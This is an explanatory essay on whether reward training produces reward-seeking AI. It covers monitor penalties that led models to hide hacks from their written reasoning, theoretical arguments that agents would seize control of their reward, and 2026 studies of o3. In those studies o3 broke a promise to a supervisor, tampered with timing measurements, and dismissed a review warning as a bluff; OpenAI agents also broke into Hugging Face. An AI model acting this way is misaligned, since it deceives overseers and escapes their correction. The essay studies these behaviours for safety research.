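Another response is to penalise hacks when a monitor detects them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. The model could then avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

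*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

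If hacks increased by 26%, as their signs in the solutions did, then unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. Someone who tracked only the language of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

A simple automaton behaves similarly if it treats the open exploit and the silent exploit as separate actions. In the earlier example, the exploit starts at 1% and passes 95% of the time. If 11.2% of the exploits are silent, as at the start of Google's run, and a monitor withholds the reward whenever the reasoning mentions the exploit, open exploits earn nothing and die out. This leaves a silent exploit with a starting probability of about 0.11%. With a step of 0.001, the monitor cuts the chance of locking onto an exploit from 98% to about 35%. With a step of 0.0001, the chance is about 99% even with the monitor, and every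 run that locks onto an exploit locks onto the silent one.

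## Does training by reward produce an agent that seeks reward?

The automaton that converged on the silent exploit had no representation of the monitor. It stopped choosing the open exploit because that action no longer brought rewards. A language model could drop a shortcut from its written reasoning in the same way, or it could work out what the monitor penalises and choose to hide the shortcut. Only in the second case would the model be reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. Researchers disagree about which kind of system reward training tends to produce, and part of the dispute is about what convergence theorems prove.

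### The argument from the limit

One side starts from an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, usually Marcus Hutter's AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a set-up in which AIXI acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every computable model of its environment, judges how plausible each one is given everything that has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Reward is its goal by definition. If learners behave more like AIXI as they become more capable, they will pursue reward too.

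Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that seeks reward would have a reason to take control of its own reward. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for writing programs that pass a test. A computer records each result and sends a reward if the record shows a pass. The agent could explain its past rewards by whether the program passed or by what the record showed. Both explanations fit its experience, because the record has always matched the result.

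The agent could test the two explanations by changing the record and leaving the program alone. If a reward follows, the designer's intended explanation is wrong, and the agent would then earn the most by controlling the record and stopping anybody from correcting it. No observation could refute the second explanation, that reward depends on the record, because every reward reaches the agent through the record.

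The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about its environment, including where its rewards come from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias toward the explanation that the designer intended.
4. An experiment to separate the two explanations would cost it little.
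5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. In a contest with a less capable opponent, the agent will probably win if winning is possible.

Some of these assumptions can fail. A system that has only ever seen chess positions would probably prefer the simple idea that winning brings reward to a theory about computer memory. An agent that cares only about the next few steps would have less reason to run the experiment, because it would use up much of that time. Cohen and colleagues discuss short horizons and training agents to imitate people as possible ways to avoid the problem, but have concerns about both.

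The argument also assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. Its defenders say that a sufficiently capable agent will do so. For example, to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, playing each one 50 times, an agent must use its early scores to work out what earns points in each game. An agent that can do this has learned to investigate where reward comes from, and it might well use the same skill elsewhere.

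### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against assuming that training with policy gradients produces an agent that seeks reward. On this view, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those need not be about reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot has been processing information about rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with them. The robot may later learn what the button does, but if its goal by then is to clear rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

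Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not necessarily select for agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who care about other things too.

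A learning automaton can come to earn nearly all the available reward without representing reward at all, so earning reward is distinct from seeking it. A proof that a learner's behaviour will maximise reward therefore implies nothing about its goals. But a more complex learner could still have reward as a goal, since either habit or planning can produce the behaviour the theorem describes.

Turner also argues that the theorems do not apply to real agents. Value iteration, for example, calculates how good each situation is by working backwards from the rewards that can follow it. If a drug on the other side of the world would bring an enormous reward, the method will eventually produce a policy of travelling there to take it. A real agent would have to discover this by experience, and one that tried every action at least once would soon die. Turner concludes that real agents will not explore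 like that, so they will not necessarily discover how to seize their own reward signal and adopt that as a policy.

### The danger of trying everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem that makes the point about exploration precise. It concerns agents that must learn to do well in any environment with computable probabilities. A policy's value is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the gap between the best possible value and its own policy's value tends to zero with probability one. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap, averaged over time, tends to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that meets the strong standard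 if its planning horizon is bounded.

The standard compares the agent's reward only with what it could still earn from its present position. An agent that has fallen into a pit and cannot get out counts as optimal if no other behaviour would now earn more. Low regret is much harder to achieve, because regret includes all the reward lost since the start.

Even so, meeting the standard is dangerous for the agent. Cohen and colleagues assume that nothing the agent can do in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever. They prove that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then either see it happen or reach a point after which it has no more recurring opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could no longer destroy itself, which they call "incapacitated". A slightly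 weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

Suppose the agent has tried some plan nine times and will never try it again. The proof uses a second environment, identical to the real one except that a tenth attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it never makes the tenth attempt in the second environment either, and it always falls short of the best possible value there. An agent that is optimal in every environment therefore cannot give up on any plan it keeps getting the chance to carry out. If each attempt at such a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500.

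A destructive outcome of this kind is a *trap* in the world, which differs from an absorbing state in the learner. When linear reward-inaction converges to a worse action, the better action is still available, and a designer can reset the action probabilities so that the learner tries it again, but a reset will not repair a machine that the learner has destroyed.

Protecting a learner from locking into the worse action can make that action more likely to destroy it. Suppose each use of the worse action in the 0.8/0.6 example has a 1% chance of destroying the machine. With a step of λ, the averaged version of linear reward-inaction uses the worse action about 3.5/λ times while converging to the better one. The machine survives about 70% of the time with a step of 0.1, but only about 3% of the time with a step of 0.01. The shrinking step of 1/(n + 1) and the plain softmax gradient both avoid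 wrong absorption, but they would eventually destroy the machine with certainty because they never stop returning to the worse action.

Turner is right that the strongest guarantees require exploration that no sensible designer would allow, but real agents may still seek reward without those guarantees. AIXI, for example, seeks only reward, even though Cohen and colleagues point out that it is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

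A Bayesian agent can permanently give up on an action that would later have brought more reward. Suppose it has two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown trial and 1 on every trial from then on, but the agent initially sees a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. Future rewards lose 10% of their value per trial. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a try on trial 100 still brings nothing, the agent should be 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try would lower its expected value to 0.46 or less, so it gives up for good, even if the rewards would have begun on trial 101.

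From outside, this looks like wrong absorption, but the agent made every choice for the sake of expected reward. It may still not maximise the reward it seeks, whereas an automaton can maximise reward without having that aim.

A planning agent could also learn that tampering with its reward would work without trying it, either by inferring this from what it knows about its own hardware or by reading about it. Turner's exploration argument is therefore strongest for learners that know only what they have tried.

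Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of handing over control tends to zero. The mentor has to avoid dangerous actions but doesn't have to recognise them, which is useful when a dangerous action is too strange for a person to think of.

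### When the trained system can learn by itself

Turner limited the 2022 argument to model-free policy gradients, which adjust behaviour without building a model of the environment. Other systems do use reward as a target when they act. The game-playing program AlphaZero searches for the moves most likely to lead to a win, which is what its reward measures. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest.

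Critics of the essay add that a model-free method can produce a system that pursues reward. For example, REINFORCE can train two neural networks to choose between two actions whose reward probabilities swap from time to time. One network has no memory, and the other receives a record of its recent choices and rewards. If the probabilities swap again after training stops, the network without memory keeps choosing as before, much like an automaton whose probabilities no longer change. The network with a record switches after a few failures, although its parameters are fixed.

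Suppose the better action is rewarded 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. Each time the chosen action, previously the better one, fails, that failure is four times as likely if the two actions have swapped reward rates as if they haven't. A network that had learned to weigh this evidence correctly, and started with odds of one in a thousand that a swap had happened, would switch actions after five failures in a row, since 4⁵ is 1,024.

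REINFORCE doesn't represent the environment or the possibility of a swap, but the trained network does, at least in effect, because doing so earned more reward during training. So we can't tell from the training method alone whether the trained system pursues reward. This matters for language models because they can respond to a long record of past events without any change to their parameters.

The example is still far from an agent that takes control of its reward signal. The network uses past rewards as evidence about which action to choose, as its designer would want. This doesn't show whether it would falsify its record of those rewards if it could.

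### Gaming a specification and pursuing the signal

Turner has since withdrawn one of the 2022 arguments, which was that reward-seeking would have to start early in training, before a learner knows what reward is. A language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the first rewards can strengthen a tendency to think about reward. The model may also have learned the stereotype that advanced AIs chase reward, and come to act it out. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still does not expect it to emerge spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

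Turner also distinguishes two behaviours that people call reward hacking. In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected answers into a program. In *reward optimisation*, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that calculates it. Turner regards nearly all the hacking seen so far as specification gaming, and the 2022 essay never ruled out specification gaming.

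Real cases can be harder to classify. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a test in which the evaluation organisation METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to speed up a piece of code. The model wrote a program that copied the reference answer, and called this a "cheating route" in a comment. It later tampered with the time measurement, which let it record any score. This interfered with the source of the score, but it doesn't show whether o3 wanted the score or had simply learned to make tests come out well.

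Turner has said what evidence would show a true reward optimiser. Somebody would have to publish a result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning:

- chooses more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, in over 70% of cases across varied tasks;
- acquired this preference from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that favour reward;
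- tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by deceiving whoever assigns it.

A further test, meant to rule out that the model was copying a stereotype about AI, is whether a model that had never read about AI would do the same thing. These criteria make the claim testable but are demanding. A system that always did what it expected its grader to reward, but never tampered with the grader, would not meet them.

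*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Anthropic, 2024), the main experiment on tampering, trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious misbehaviour, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. Turner counts 8 rewrites in about 33,000 trials, and on any count the rate was well below 1%. This fits the prediction that models will not readily tamper. But a low rate is weak protection if training then rewards tampering, because under the averaged version of linear reward-inaction, a rewarded exploit's initial rarity does little to delay it from becoming common.

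### Evidence from 2026

An experimenter trying to tell a reward-seeker from a system that acts out of habit has to change what the system expects to bring reward without giving it any new rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with models from the training of o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these were reversed. The documents didn't describe how any AI behaved.

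Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Stage of o3's reinforcement learning | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
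| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four stages of training, models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. Their preferences changed much less when the disagreement was between two of the other parties.

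Training that rewards hacking seems to strengthen reward-seeking. Redwood Research had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. When Højmark and colleagues changed which of two coding styles the grader was said to prefer, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted its style by 33 percentage points on average, and the hacking version shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15. The documents describing the grader's preference never mentioned test files, so the hacking models had learned something more general than editing those files.

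A simple automaton could not behave like this, because it could not interpret a document about the grader. The late o3 model changed its behaviour because of what it had come to believe about the grader, which is close to the definition of reward-seeking.

The trend over time comes from only one training run, before any safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways, but to explain the trend, these side effects would have to grow during training, and only for the grader. The results also do not meet Turner's criteria, because the models tried to please the grader but did not interfere with it.

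Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, found that o3 reasoned more about rewards, graders and monitors as its reinforcement learning progressed, even in tasks where its reasoning did not get longer. It also searched its environment for a grader more often. Yet it rarely succeeded in hacking its training tasks during this period, and its rate of misaligned actions on one closely studied test was about the same at the end as at the start.

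Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, this kind of reasoning about the grader fell from 55% of attempts to 3%, and misaligned actions fell from 95% to under 1%. In an impossible coding task, the reasoning fell only from 62% to 58%. In the log test, the model may have acquired better motives, or it may have just stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

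*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests this conflict by instructing a model to give one kind of number while hinting that another kind earns the reward. The late o3 model followed the hint more often than the early one or the released version. It did so even when the researchers encoded the hint in a notoriously unreadable programming language. When they warned that people would review its reasoning if it used the hint, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

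None of these tests shows why a model wants the grader's approval. It could value approval for its own sake, or it could want to get through training with some other goal intact. Both kinds of model would think about the grader and act on what they expected it to reward. The second kind would be more worrying, because it would have no reason to please a grader that could no longer affect it. In the discussion of the toy environment, one of the researchers writes that they cannot yet tell the two apart in a real model.

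In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the blogger nostalgebraist accepts that models sometimes pursue reward but doubts that they do so everywhere. The post distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes", which persist despite evidence that they no longer work, from "flexible reward-pursuit". For instance, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has habits of phrasing that probably pleased an automatic judge in training. A user can convince the model that these habits are annoying, and it will explain why but keep using them, like an automaton that keeps choosing an action after the rewards have stopped.

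An agent that pursues a goal flexibly, by contrast, notices what fails and tries something else. OpenAI agents had to do this in July 2026 to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Nostalgebraist describes the models in incidents like this as seeking reward on the task at hand.

According to nostalgebraist, the same models rarely behave this way in everyday work, perhaps because they can detect when a task looks like it will be graded. Bronson Schoen, one of the researchers behind the o3 studies, disputes how much weight one user's experience deserves and says models hack fairly regularly in ordinary coding. The two accounts agree more than the exchange suggests, since Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations but not others. If so, reward-seeking will tend to appear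 in tests that look like tests and may go unnoticed in ordinary use.
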